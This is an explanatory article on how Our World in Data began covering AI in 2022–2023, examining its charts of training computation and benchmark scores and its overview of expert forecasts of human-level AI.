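# Our World in Data on AI progress and AI risk, 2022–2023

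## How and why Our World in Data took up artificial intelligence

Our World in Data (OWID) is a free online publication that uses charts and articles to explain large global problems such as poverty, disease, war and climate change. Max Roser, an economist at the University of Oxford, founded it in 2011 as a side project. The non-profit Global Change Data Lab now publishes it with researchers at Oxford. Much of the site consists of topic pages. Each gathers OWID's charts and articles on one subject, and staff update it over time. In late 2022 OWID added a topic page on artificial intelligence (AI), with 29 charts and five articles.

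By then OWID had a very large audience, much of it due to COVID-19. It began the pandemic with six staff, and by 2021 more than 130 million people had used its COVID-19 figures, according to the notes to *Max Roser on building the world's best source of COVID-19 data*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Edouard Mathieu, a data scientist, joined in 2020 to help count tests. He and his colleagues checked the websites of some 200 countries, and occasionally health ministers' tweets, and from December 2020 they did the same for vaccinations. For about six months the World Health Organization published no vaccination figures, so OWID was the only worldwide source. The BBC, The Guardian and The New York Times used its numbers in their own dashboards. Mathieu, by then OWID's head of data, gave this account in *Edouard Mathieu on Our World in Data*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview of 15 October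 2022. The interview is also the best evidence of what he and his colleagues thought about AI shortly before the launch.

Three terms recur in writing on the subject. In Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), Roser defined human-level AI as a machine, or a network of machines, that can carry out the same range of tasks as humans. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, however its abilities compare with a person's. The alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI system pursue what people want, and how to keep it under control if it does not.

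### From a forum question to a topic page

OWID's interest in AI data goes back at least to the winter of 2021–22. In November 2021 Mathieu had just attended an effective altruism conference, part of a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others. In *How can we make Our World in Data more useful*, Mathieu (2021) asked users of the movement's online forum what OWID should add to its site. AI came up several times. Nuño Sempere proposed that OWID work with Jaime Sevilla, who was collecting data on the size, performance and training cost of large machine learning models. Another user wanted a page on AI progress that would explain why very powerful AI might arrive this century, and a third asked for figures on the growth of AI safety as an academic field. On 15 February 2022 Mathieu replied under Sempere's suggestion that OWID now had a first chart from the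 data collected by Sevilla's group, showing how much computation developers had used in large training runs.

A month later, Roser named AI as a danger in *The future is vast*, an Our World in Data essay published on 15 March 2022. The essay estimates how many people might still be born. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, it has some 800,000 years left. With a steady population of 11 billion and an average life of 88 years, about 100 trillion people would be born in that time, compared with about 117 billion so far. Roser used the comparison to introduce longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. A catastrophe that ended human history would destroy that future. Besides nuclear weapons, he wrote, two risks "worry me greatly": pandemics, especially from engineered pathogens,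 and AI. Either could lead to disaster as a weapon or through an accident.

Roser appealed to the interests of distant generations, but he also argued that these risks are among the most pressing issues of the time even if one considers only people alive today and counts only deaths. A reader can therefore reject longtermism and still accept his reason for covering AI. He last revised the text on 10 August 2022, and the passage on AI may owe its present wording to that revision. The people he thanked for comments included Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Anders Sandberg, who studied risks to humanity's survival at Oxford.

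Roser then announced the essay on the effective altruism forum in *A new Our World in Data article on longtermism*. He wrote that OWID wanted to do more work useful to longtermists, and that Mathieu and their colleague Charlie Giattino were starting to visualise data on AI. Giattino also worked with Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) on *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine learning researchers that came out in June. OWID had covered nuclear war and infectious disease for years, and Roser added AI to the dangers he already took seriously, which doesn't look like a change of mind. In these accounts, neither he nor Mathieu described having once thought the risk small.

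By October 2022 OWID had published several charts of AI data, but Mathieu still did not know how to introduce the subject. He said so on Hear This Idea, when the hosts asked what problem he was stuck on. A writer could not begin with AI safety, he said, because the idea makes no sense to most people. The writer has to explain what AI is and what it already does to society before asking whether it could match human ability, what would happen if it did, and what researchers expect. He compared this kind of introduction to a train that takes readers from knowing nothing about AI to knowing what people in AI safety know. The train has to stop at every station, he said, and people who have read a lot about AI tend to forget the early ones.

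He expected OWID's record to make the job harder. After COVID-19, few readers would ask why OWID wrote about pandemics. AI seemed just as obvious a choice to the staff, but he thought it would seem "pretty random" to people who knew the site for its work on poverty and climate change.

Part of his own motive came from the slow response to the pandemic in early 2020, which had made him more pessimistic about crises that unfold in days. He said that if someone built an AI with general human abilities tomorrow, governments would have no idea how to react, and that the researchers who worry about such an event had hardly discussed what they would want governments to do. He wanted people to have that debate in advance. OWID's staff give a more civic reason on their topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*. They write that a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers now decides how this technology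 develops, and that OWID wants to help change that by supporting a wider public conversation.

### The launch and its dates

Mathieu (2023), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the effective altruism forum in June 2023, recalled "a new topic page, 5 articles, and 29 charts late last year". Roser wrote the articles. With the dates that OWID now shows, they are:

- *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (6 December 2022), in which he looks at how the field has developed in order to judge what might come next.
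- *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (15 December 2022), on why people find it hard to take such a transformation seriously, how to imagine it, and what is at stake.
- *AI timelines* (7 February 2023), a summary of forecasts of human-level AI from surveys of researchers, from the forecasting platform Metaculus and from a long study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.
- *Technology over the long run* (22 February 2023), which uses past technology to give a sense of how much the world can change within one lifetime.
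- *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* (2023) (29 March 2023), on the growth of the field over the previous decade and the recent rise in investment.

A sixth article on the page, about the scaling of AI systems, dates from January 2025 and does not belong to the launch.

The three 2023 dates that OWID now gives are too late. Roser wrote the timelines article in November 2022, and another site republished it on 18 December. Around New Year, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised all five articles in *Future Matters*, their newsletter on longtermism and existential risk. This was about five weeks before the timelines article's current date and nearly three months before the investment article's. OWID probably reissued the three articles on its site in early 2023. *AI timelines* (Aldred, 2023), a post on the forum, linked to the timelines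 article on 7 February, the same date OWID now gives for it.

A version of the investment article had been online since 2022, although its date makes it look like a response to the excitement of spring 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. OWID's interest in AI also predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, after the February chart, the March essay and the October interview. Mathieu recalled that OWID's work launched "just a few weeks before" the craze, and he considered that timing its main limitation.

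### How OWID chooses its subjects

In the same session a user asked how OWID decides what to cover. Mathieu answered with three tests, adapted from the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness that effective altruists use to compare causes.

The test of importance is close to the original. OWID considers whether a problem kills people, causes suffering or makes societies unstable, or whether a topic unlocks progress or preserves something valuable. It has changed tractability and neglectedness more. Tractability usually means how much good extra effort would do, but for OWID it means whether enough reliable, up-to-date data exist to cover the topic. Neglectedness usually refers to how little money and labour a problem receives. Mathieu applied it to coverage, asking whether other media and institutions already explain the topic accurately, whether misconceptions are common,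 and whether good data sit unused because nobody has presented them well. A topic that fails on importance or data is not "OWID material". Among topics that pass both tests, neglectedness typically determines which move up a very long wish list.

About half a year after the launch, Mathieu described the general practice but did not say how the staff had scored AI. AI meets some of the tests better than others.

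AI qualified as important because of what it might do. Unlike malaria, it had no death toll, and Roser's argument concerned catastrophes that had not happened. OWID does not write at length about every risk that somebody considers grave, so publishing five articles on AI showed that it gave the subject high priority. When a forum user asked about the welfare of wild animals, Mathieu replied that there was no consensus that it was one of the world's largest problems, though OWID might one day present it as an "interesting angle". OWID updates its charts on terrorism so that people can compare it with other causes of death, but Mathieu told Hear This Idea that the staff no longer think it worth spending much time on articles about it, because the data show it to be a lesser problem.

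Data were the weak point. Mathieu said in the interview that on most topics that concern longtermists, "you can't really make a line chart of much at all", since the topics are potential technologies and risks. OWID can plot stockpiles of nuclear weapons because the warheads exist and people count them. AI also had things to count, including computation, investment, scientific papers and test scores, and a research group called Epoch had begun to publish good figures on the largest models. These numbers got AI through OWID's filter for data, but they measure the growth of the technology. AI passed the filter for importance, and was covered so prominently, because of the harm it might cause, which the numbers don't measure. A chart of rising computation, for example, does not give the probability of a disaster or show whether anyone is getting better at preventing one.

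Mathieu and Roser both knew of gaps in the data. Mathieu wanted a survey that would put the same questions about AI to the same people every six months or every year, but had found little beyond isolated polls. A commenter on *A new Our World in Data article on longtermism* asked for yearly figures on spending to improve the very long-term future. Roser replied that this was on OWID's list but would take someone a lot of time, and the team was too small. Mathieu also doubted that charts of computation would mean much to newcomers, and that forecasts belonged next to measured data. The remaining option was to explain the subject in writing, and Mathieu told Hear This Idea that much of the work on such topics is "writing and explaining to people why we think this is an important problem".

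AI did best on the third test, neglect, which a topic meets when good data on it exist but have not been presented clearly. In the autumn of 2022, Epoch's data were frequently updated and, in Mathieu's view, badly needed, but people who knew nothing about AI could make little sense of them.

### Effective altruism and the donors

The forum, the borrowed tests and the acknowledgements in Roser's essay all suggest a connection to effective altruism, which Mathieu has discussed openly. When the hosts of Hear This Idea asked him whether everyone at OWID was an effective altruist, he said no, and that he thought it important that not everyone was. He said OWID was "not an EA organisation". It began separately from the movement, at about the same time. Some of the staff had only heard of effective altruism, while he and a couple of others were quite involved. He said that the movement's researchers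 use OWID's data and that the movement's ideas inform OWID's work.

In June 2023, Mathieu praised the standards of reasoning in the movement he was involved in, but complained that many of its members dismissed public relations and the dull work of building stable institutions. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the largest backers of longtermist causes, had collapsed some months earlier.

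In the same session, James Özden, a forum user, asked whether OWID's newer work on longtermism was connected to a donation he vaguely remembered from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on giving with a view to the long-term future. Mathieu replied that the grant dated from 2020, that it was unrestricted, and that OWID had spent it on product development across the site. The longtermism article appeared about two years later and was "entirely disconnected from this donation". Some other grants have conditions, but only general ones, such as expanding the work on COVID-19 or improving the content on democracy. He wrote that funders never review or influence the content, and that they typically get a yearly report with links to what is already online.

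This is OWID's own assurance, though Mathieu did point to the page of the 2020 annual report that covers the Longview grant. It also leaves open whether any restricted grant was for work on AI. Özden asked about longtermism, and Mathieu's examples of restricted grants do not mention AI, but he did not present them as a full list.

Mathieu conceded one link, which he called "slightly pedantic": OWID cares about the long-term flourishing of humanity, which is why Longview gave it money and why it introduced its readers to longtermism. The influence of such shared concerns is easier to see in the AI work than that of any donation. A forum user recommended Sevilla's data in November 2021, and by February 2022 OWID had made a chart from them.

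## The charts of computation and capabilities

Most of the evidence in Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022) is in two charts. One plots the computation used to train AI systems since 1950, and the other compares the test scores of AI systems with those of people.

### Training computation since 1950

Training is the stage at which a machine learning system adjusts itself to its data. Researchers measure training computation in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, and a petaFLOP is a quadrillion FLOP. Each circle on Roser's chart is one AI system, placed by its date and its training computation. The earliest is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. It could find its way out of a maze and remember the route. The latest systems include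 DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions, and PaLM, a language model from Google.

The data came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which gathered figures for 123 milestone systems. By the end of that year, Sevilla and some of his co-authors were working together as Epoch.

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each grid line stands for 100 times as much computation as the line below it. On an ordinary axis, if PaLM's circle sat one metre above the baseline, the largest system of 2012 would sit less than a thousandth of a millimetre above it. On a logarithmic axis, growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. The trend in Roser's chart steepens around 2010. Training computation doubled about every 20 months before then, roughly in line with Moore's law (the observation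 that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), and about every six months afterwards. Climbing from one grid line to the next took about eleven years at the old rate and takes a little over three at the new one.

Roser illustrates the faster rate by comparing PaLM with AlexNet, an image recognition system that had used more training computation than any other by 2012. AlexNet used 470 petaFLOP and PaLM, ten years later, used about 2.5 billion. That is an increase of about 5.3 million times, or a little over 22 doublings, one every five to six months. At the old rate, computation would have doubled six times in the decade, a 64-fold increase. Roser's endnote gives PaLM's computation as 2.7 billion petaFLOP but uses 2.5 billion in the calculation. With 2.7 billion, the ratio is 5.7 million and the doubling time barely changes. Human Progress' *Training Computation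 of Notable AI Has Doubled Every Six Months* quotes a later OWID passage that compares AlexNet with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Gemini, 11 years after AlexNet, used 100 million times as much computation, which is one doubling every five months.

The growth rates are less exact than they look on the chart. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that computation doubled every 17 to 29 months before 2010, based on only 19 systems, and every four to nine months after that. They also thought that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo, and that computation within this group doubled only about every ten months. They chose the group's members by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards, and they warned that the slower growth might be noise. When they looked only at models that set a new record, growth was equally fast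 before and after September 2015, which supports Roser's simpler account. Some of the figures are Epoch's estimates, and Our World in Data's current version of the chart, *Computation used to train notable AI models*, separates these from the figures that developers reported.

In the chart's title, Roser also says that AI systems have become more powerful as training computation has increased. The chart alone can't establish this, because it doesn't measure what the systems can do. Roser described computation as one of three factors behind AI's abilities, along with algorithms and training data. He also noted that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been falling exponentially, so a chart of computation may understate progress. The trend in training computation mattered to him partly because Ajeya Cotra had based a forecast of transformative AI on it.

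### Test scores and the human baseline

Roser's evidence on ability comes from the other chart. The original, in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), tracks AI systems on several benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. Each test is scored differently, so *Dynabench* puts the results on a common scale. On OWID's version, the first AI score on a test is –100 and human performance is 0.

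Kiela and three co-authors explained the calculation in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a blog post of 2023. The starting score is the best one reported in the paper that introduced the test. If S is that score, H the human score and X the score of a later system, the position on OWID's chart is

100 × (X − H) / |S − H|.

Suppose people score 90 on a test and the first system scores 60. A later system that scores 75 has closed half the gap and appears at –50, and one that scores 93 appears at +10. Different tests look alike on this scale, but ten points on one line can represent a much bigger improvement than ten points on another.

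When a line crosses zero, a system has scored higher than the people who supplied the baseline. By 2022 this had happened in every domain on the chart, from handwriting recognition to language understanding. Ten years earlier, Roser wrote, no machine could reliably recognise language or images at a human level. But a high score on a reading test doesn't make a system a better reader in general. Roser described performance outside the tests as "mixed" and said that systems still did much worse than people in some real-world cases. He noted in an endnote that they can fail in surprising ways.

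Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach the human level, while systems overtook people on the newer tests within a few years. Roser warned readers not to make too much of this difference, because the slope of each line depends partly on when researchers began to compare machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, its line would look flatter.

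Kiela and colleagues used the figure for a different purpose, to show how quickly fixed tests stop being useful. They argued that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples because biases in the tests made them artificially easy. On two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the best models scored above 90%. On the later rounds of a test that people had written to fool such models, they scored no higher than 50%. As a remedy, Kiela and colleagues proposed Dynabench, a platform on which people keep writing new questions that current models get wrong. The scores did rise, so Roser could fairly use the figure as evidence of progress, but the rise is steep partly because the tests were weak.

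The human scores have problems too. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had obtained them for two benchmarks of language understanding, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. On almost all SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions given to the systems, in one case 3%. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour, which may have affected how hard they tried. For the first version of SQuAD, the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and marked it against other workers' answers, which probably understated how well people do.

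Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but when the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, the official answer is yes. A system trained on similar data can pick up patterns that lead it to that answer, while a sensible person loses the point. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also found high levels of disagreement between people's answers to questions from common benchmarks and the official ones. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language models, but also that nobody could yet show that people were still better.

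They did not discuss OWID's chart, but their criticism applies to it because the current version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, includes both SQuAD and SuperGLUE. If the human score is too low, a line crosses zero too early. Roser's explanation that AI had outscored "the humans who did the same test" is also not quite right for tasks on which people answered fewer questions than the AI did. An inaccurate human score doesn't affect whether AI scores rose, so the chart is better evidence that AI improved than of the year it overtook people.

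The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to a similar graph in the journal Nature in her post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, which takes its title from a Nature headline. She complained that the headline rested on results from particular benchmarks. OWID's chart is open to the same complaint because it labels test results as abilities. Its "handwriting recognition" data come from MNIST, a test of recognising single handwritten digits, and its "math problem-solving" data come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

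### Mathieu's missing measure

These broad labels do make the chart easier for the newcomers OWID had in mind. On Hear This Idea, Mathieu had said that a chart of computation would be a very bad way to introduce his parents to AI. But simpler measures, such as the number of conference papers, were too crude to show much about what AI can do. Scores on a single benchmark, such as the image recognition test ImageNet, need a lot of explanation and cover only some of its abilities.

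He wanted something in between, a measure of the combined abilities of the best models that would show how close they were to general intelligence. He imagined a yearly competition in which each system would have to pass the Turing test, play a range of games and pass a high school mathematics exam. He admitted that this was "almost impossible to do". A more modest idea was a grid of 16 small charts, one for each game at which AI had become stronger than people, perhaps without labels on the vertical axes. The chart of test scores is fairly close to that, since readers can follow it without knowing how the tests work.

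Epoch has since built a combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the difficulty of different benchmarks to place models on one scale. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* extends a closely related version of this method to include human baselines. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. The index fills much of the gap that Mathieu described, although a newcomer would still need an explanation of what a point is.

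### What OWID has added since

OWID extended the chart of test scores to 12 benchmarks, including programming and mathematics tests, with data that Kiela and his co-authors published in a 2023 post. In that post they called their 2021 plot "hopelessly outdated". OWID last updated its chart in April 2024, with data up to 2023, and the next update is due in January 2027. For now, the chart shows how AI reached the human baseline on older tests but is a poor guide to current ability.

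In Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), Veronika Samborska argued that much of the recent progress had come from making existing kinds of systems bigger. She compared the growth of computation with that of training data, which had doubled about every nine to ten months since 2010, and of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, which had doubled about every year. Data, parameters and computation have to grow together, because a model needs more parameters to learn from more data, and both require more computation. The largest training run by then had used 50 billion petaFLOP, 20 times as much as PaLM.

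Samborska also gave a safety reason for tracking these inputs. Some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, seemed to appear abruptly once models reached a certain size, and a harmful ability that appeared this way would be hard to anticipate. In an endnote, she mentioned the main objection, that the jump may come from how researchers score the test.

In May 2025 OWID published a chart that is much easier to explain to a newcomer, *The length of software tasks AI systems can do on their own*. It uses data from the research organisation METR, which measured how long each of 170 tasks takes a human professional. Before 2023 the best systems could do only tasks that take people about ten seconds, such as picking the right file. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could do 20-minute tasks, such as finding and fixing small bugs, 80% of the time. OWID cautioned that it was unclear how far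 the results apply beyond these tasks, and wrote that systems might handle tasks of days or longer if the pace held for a few years. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Some of the newest charts cover the use of AI and its electricity consumption. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* presents country figures from a Microsoft report on the first quarter of 2026, some of them filled in from regional data. Our World in Data's *Economic inequality, AI energy use, Hannah Ritchie's book, and more*, published in July 2026, reports that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in the previous year, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that those focused on AI used 0.5%. Data centres used 5% of electricity in the United States and more than 20% in some states, and Our World in Data considered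 this concentration arguably a bigger issue than the global total.

### The article's claims four years on

In an article published in December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, Roser wrote that AI systems were "not yet able to produce long, coherent texts". Current models write coherent reports many pages long. Roser edited the article in October 2024, but only for grammar and layout, and the sentence was still there in March 2026. He had also wondered whether people would one day read a bestselling novel by an AI, which depends on what readers want as well as on whether a model can keep a long text coherent.

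Roser wrote, prematurely, that by 2017 AI could generate pictures, at that stage mostly of faces, that were hard to tell from photographs. A broader comparison by Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das, published in December 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that American adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as artificial about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to guessing.

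Roser's statement that there were "no signs" of the trends reaching limits "anytime soon" has held up well for computation. Epoch AI finds that the training computation of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is faster than the six-month doubling Roser reported, but it is not clear evidence of a further acceleration, because Epoch's figure covers only the leading language models and his covered notable systems of all kinds. Epoch's figure is also an average over several years, which could hide a recent change.

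Money and chips are the more likely constraints. Epoch estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply them by about 150 in four years. PaLM cost an estimated $9–23 million. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than the largest training runs, by 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If both rates continue, the largest runs will have to use a growing share of the world's AI chips or last longer. Epoch nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030. In an endnote, Roser cited an estimate by Epoch researchers that growth in training computation would most likely fall back to the pace of Moore's law in the early 2030s.

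## The overview of expert timelines

Roser's charts of computation and test scores stop at the present. To show what might come next, he put several forecasts on one chart in *AI timelines*. A timeline here is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist, usually stated as the year by which it has a 50% chance of existing.

The chart covers 1,128 people, according to Our World in Data: 812 AI experts who took part in one of three surveys, 315 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the non-profit Open Philanthropy. Each of the 812 experts gave a separate answer, but the 315 Metaculus users contribute one combined estimate and Cotra's dates come from a long study, so the chart does not show 1,128 comparable forecasts.

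### The three surveys

The most recent survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), has its own chart. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the Berkeley research group contacted people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. They also had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and assume that nothing badly disrupted science.

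Each vertical line on Roser's chart marks the year by which one expert thought there was a 50% chance that human-level AI would exist. Half of the experts named a year before 2061, and 90% named one within the next 100 years. A few thought it would never exist.

AI Impacts arrived at nearly the same date using a different method. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the year as 2060, after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

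Roser counted 352 experts in the first version of his article and counts 356 in the present one. OWID gives no reason for the change, which may come from a similar correction to the data and is too small to matter. The 356 are about half of the respondents. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, so some of the 738 never saw this one. Roser writes in an endnote that 356 people answered it completely, while Grace and colleagues later counted 461 valid answers. Roser doesn't say which answers OWID left out.

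The two older surveys used other definitions. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when machines would match or exceed a typical human at 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do.

### Metaculus and Cotra

Metaculus combines the forecasts of many people and tracks how well they perform. Roser explained that its users are not AI experts but people who put effort into forecasting, and that groups can assign surprisingly accurate probabilities when they have good incentives and feedback. In November 2022, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that somebody would announce an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with broad human abilities, by 2040. Roser wrote that the date had moved about a decade earlier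 that spring, after several breakthroughs came sooner than many had anticipated. His endnote gives the date as 2058 in March and 2040 in July.

A mirror of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on another forecasting site quotes the criteria, which call for a single unified software system. Among other things, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and are instructed to ask difficult questions.

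Cotra based her forecast on computation rather than a survey. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then when that much would be affordable. Her example of such a system was a "virtual professional", a program that could do roughly all the economically useful work that an educated person can do remotely from a computer, a hundred times faster and at a similar or lower cost.

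Cotra estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second and combined this with several hypotheses about how much training a machine would need. Under the "lifetime anchor", it needs as much computation as a brain performs by about the age of 32. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, to take a round number, that is about 10^24 operations over 32 years (roughly a billion seconds). PaLM was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations and was not transformative, so the lifetime anchor is too low under that assumption. According to a note in AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, Cotra argued that the computation evolution performed in producing human intelligence is an upper bound on what a machine would need. She then extended past trends to the year when the required computation would be cheap enough. She called the measurement of brain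 computation "conceptually fraught and empirically murky".

In her median scenario, transformative AI had a 50% chance of being possible and affordable by 2050. That date was 2040 in the most aggressive scenario she found plausible and 2090 in the most conservative. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, the date in her most aggressive scenario two years earlier.

### Disagreement on dates, agreement on seriousness

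Roser concluded that experts disagree widely about when human-level AI will exist, but that most of them take the prospect seriously.

The chart shows that experts disree, with some expecting human-level AI within a few years and others not for many decades. Individual experts were also unsure. On average, those surveyed by Zhang and colleagues gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2105. Roser stressed that, because of this uncertainty, human-level AI could come much later than the median date or soon enough to leave little time to prepare.

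It is harder to establish Roser's claim that most people who study the question see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years. In all three surveys, more than half of the experts named a year in the 2060s or earlier. But the surveys asked what machines would be able to do, and only Cotra asked about an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Roser inferred that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would transform the world. That inference is reasonable, but the effect would depend on adoption, which AI Impacts had told its respondents to leave aside.

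*Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023), the World Economic Forum's reprint of the article, makes the same shift from ability to transformation. Its summary says that 90% of the experts believe it is plausible that "the AI transformation" could happen within 100 years, but the experts had given dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AI reaching a certain level of ability.

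The Metaculus forecast fits the conclusion even less well. By the end of 2022, it and Cotra's forecast both stood at 2040, but they were about different events. A program could pass a long Turing test without changing the economy much, and Roser himself noted that the system Cotra described would have a much more transformative impact than the one on Metaculus.

The experts may not have paid close attention to the definitions either. Those asked about 90% of economically relevant tasks gave an average date of 2060, and those asked about every task gave a median of 2061, though the last tenth of the tasks ought to take extra time. The three years between the surveys complicate the comparison, but perhaps many respondents were answering a looser question about when machines will be as capable as people.

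Roser's choice of sources also made the agreement look closer than it was. Cotra's is the only forecast on the chart that comes from an explicit model. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal version of the 2024 preprint, lists several other model-based forecasts. Their medians range from 2052, for the approach that starts from the brain, to after 2100 for two models and after 3000 for another. Roser mentioned one of these later forecasts, Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, at the end of his article but did not plot it.

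The evidence does support Roser's more modest statement, earlier in the article, that AI researchers do not dismiss extremely powerful AI as fantasy. That was enough to justify his complaint that discussions of the future of the climate, the economy and politics rarely mentioned the possibility, sometimes "not even in a footnote".

### All tasks or all occupations

Roser warned readers not to overstate the surveys' results. Experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting it, and in many fields they have a poor record. He cited Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, two years before the brothers flew themselves.

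He also warned that experts answer logically identical questions differently when the wording changes. All the surveys except the 2018 one asked the question in two ways. One group of respondents said how many years it would take for the probability of human-level AI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and a second group said how probable it was within a given number of years. The second group gave later dates. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, its median was 2070, compared with 2050 for the first group.

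A much larger difference appears when researchers ask about occupations. AI Impacts gave a smaller random group of respondents a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, with occupations no later than tasks. Grace and colleagues report the following results for 2022 and for a larger survey in 2023:

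| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks: 10% chance by | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks: 50% chance by | 2060 | 2047 |
| Valid answers about tasks | 461 | 1,714 |
| All occupations: 10% chance by | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations: 50% chance by | 2164 | 2116 |
| Valid answers about occupations | 202 | 774 |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work, or the actual replacement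 of workers, even though the question was only about feasibility.

In another result from 2023, researchers estimated how far their own area had moved toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is closer to the answer for all tasks (24 years) than for all occupations (93 years). This is weak support for the answer about tasks, because doing well in each area of AI research is not the same as doing every human task.

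Roser told readers about the gap in an appendix, with the 2016 survey's figures of 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. AI Impacts had not yet analysed the 2022 answers about occupations, but Grace had warned in August 2022, in a text that Stein-Perlman (2022) reposted as *2022 AI expert survey results*, that the headline figure "biasedly" left them out. The main article should have included this caveat, because the claim that most experts see an even chance within 50 years does not hold once the answers about occupations are included. Experts still took the possibility seriously, since even these answers gave a combined 10% chance by 2050.

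### Who answered

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 did not reply, and their views may have differed from those of the researchers who did. Roser conceded in an endnote that OWID could not rule this out. He pointed to earlier surveys that had found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in characteristics such as education, gender and citations.

Grace and colleagues examined the problem more closely in 2023, when 15% responded. They considered this normal for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations, for which one analysis would predict about 10%. They offered $50 for taking part and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to reduce self-selection by people with strong opinions. However, the invitations linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more.

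They then compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. People in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Citation counts made no significant difference to the dates respondents predicted. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. The comparison covers only characteristics the researchers could look up, not the opinions of people who did not respond.

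AISafety.info raises a different objection, that people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to study AI safety because the problem seems more urgent to them. This objection applies to Cotra more than to the surveys, which went to authors at general machine learning conferences. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

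### OWID's caution about forecasts

In October 2022, Mathieu of OWID thought that forecasts from anonymous people would puzzle readers. A month later, Roser included the Metaculus forecast but explained who the forecasters are and why a group of them might be worth listening to.

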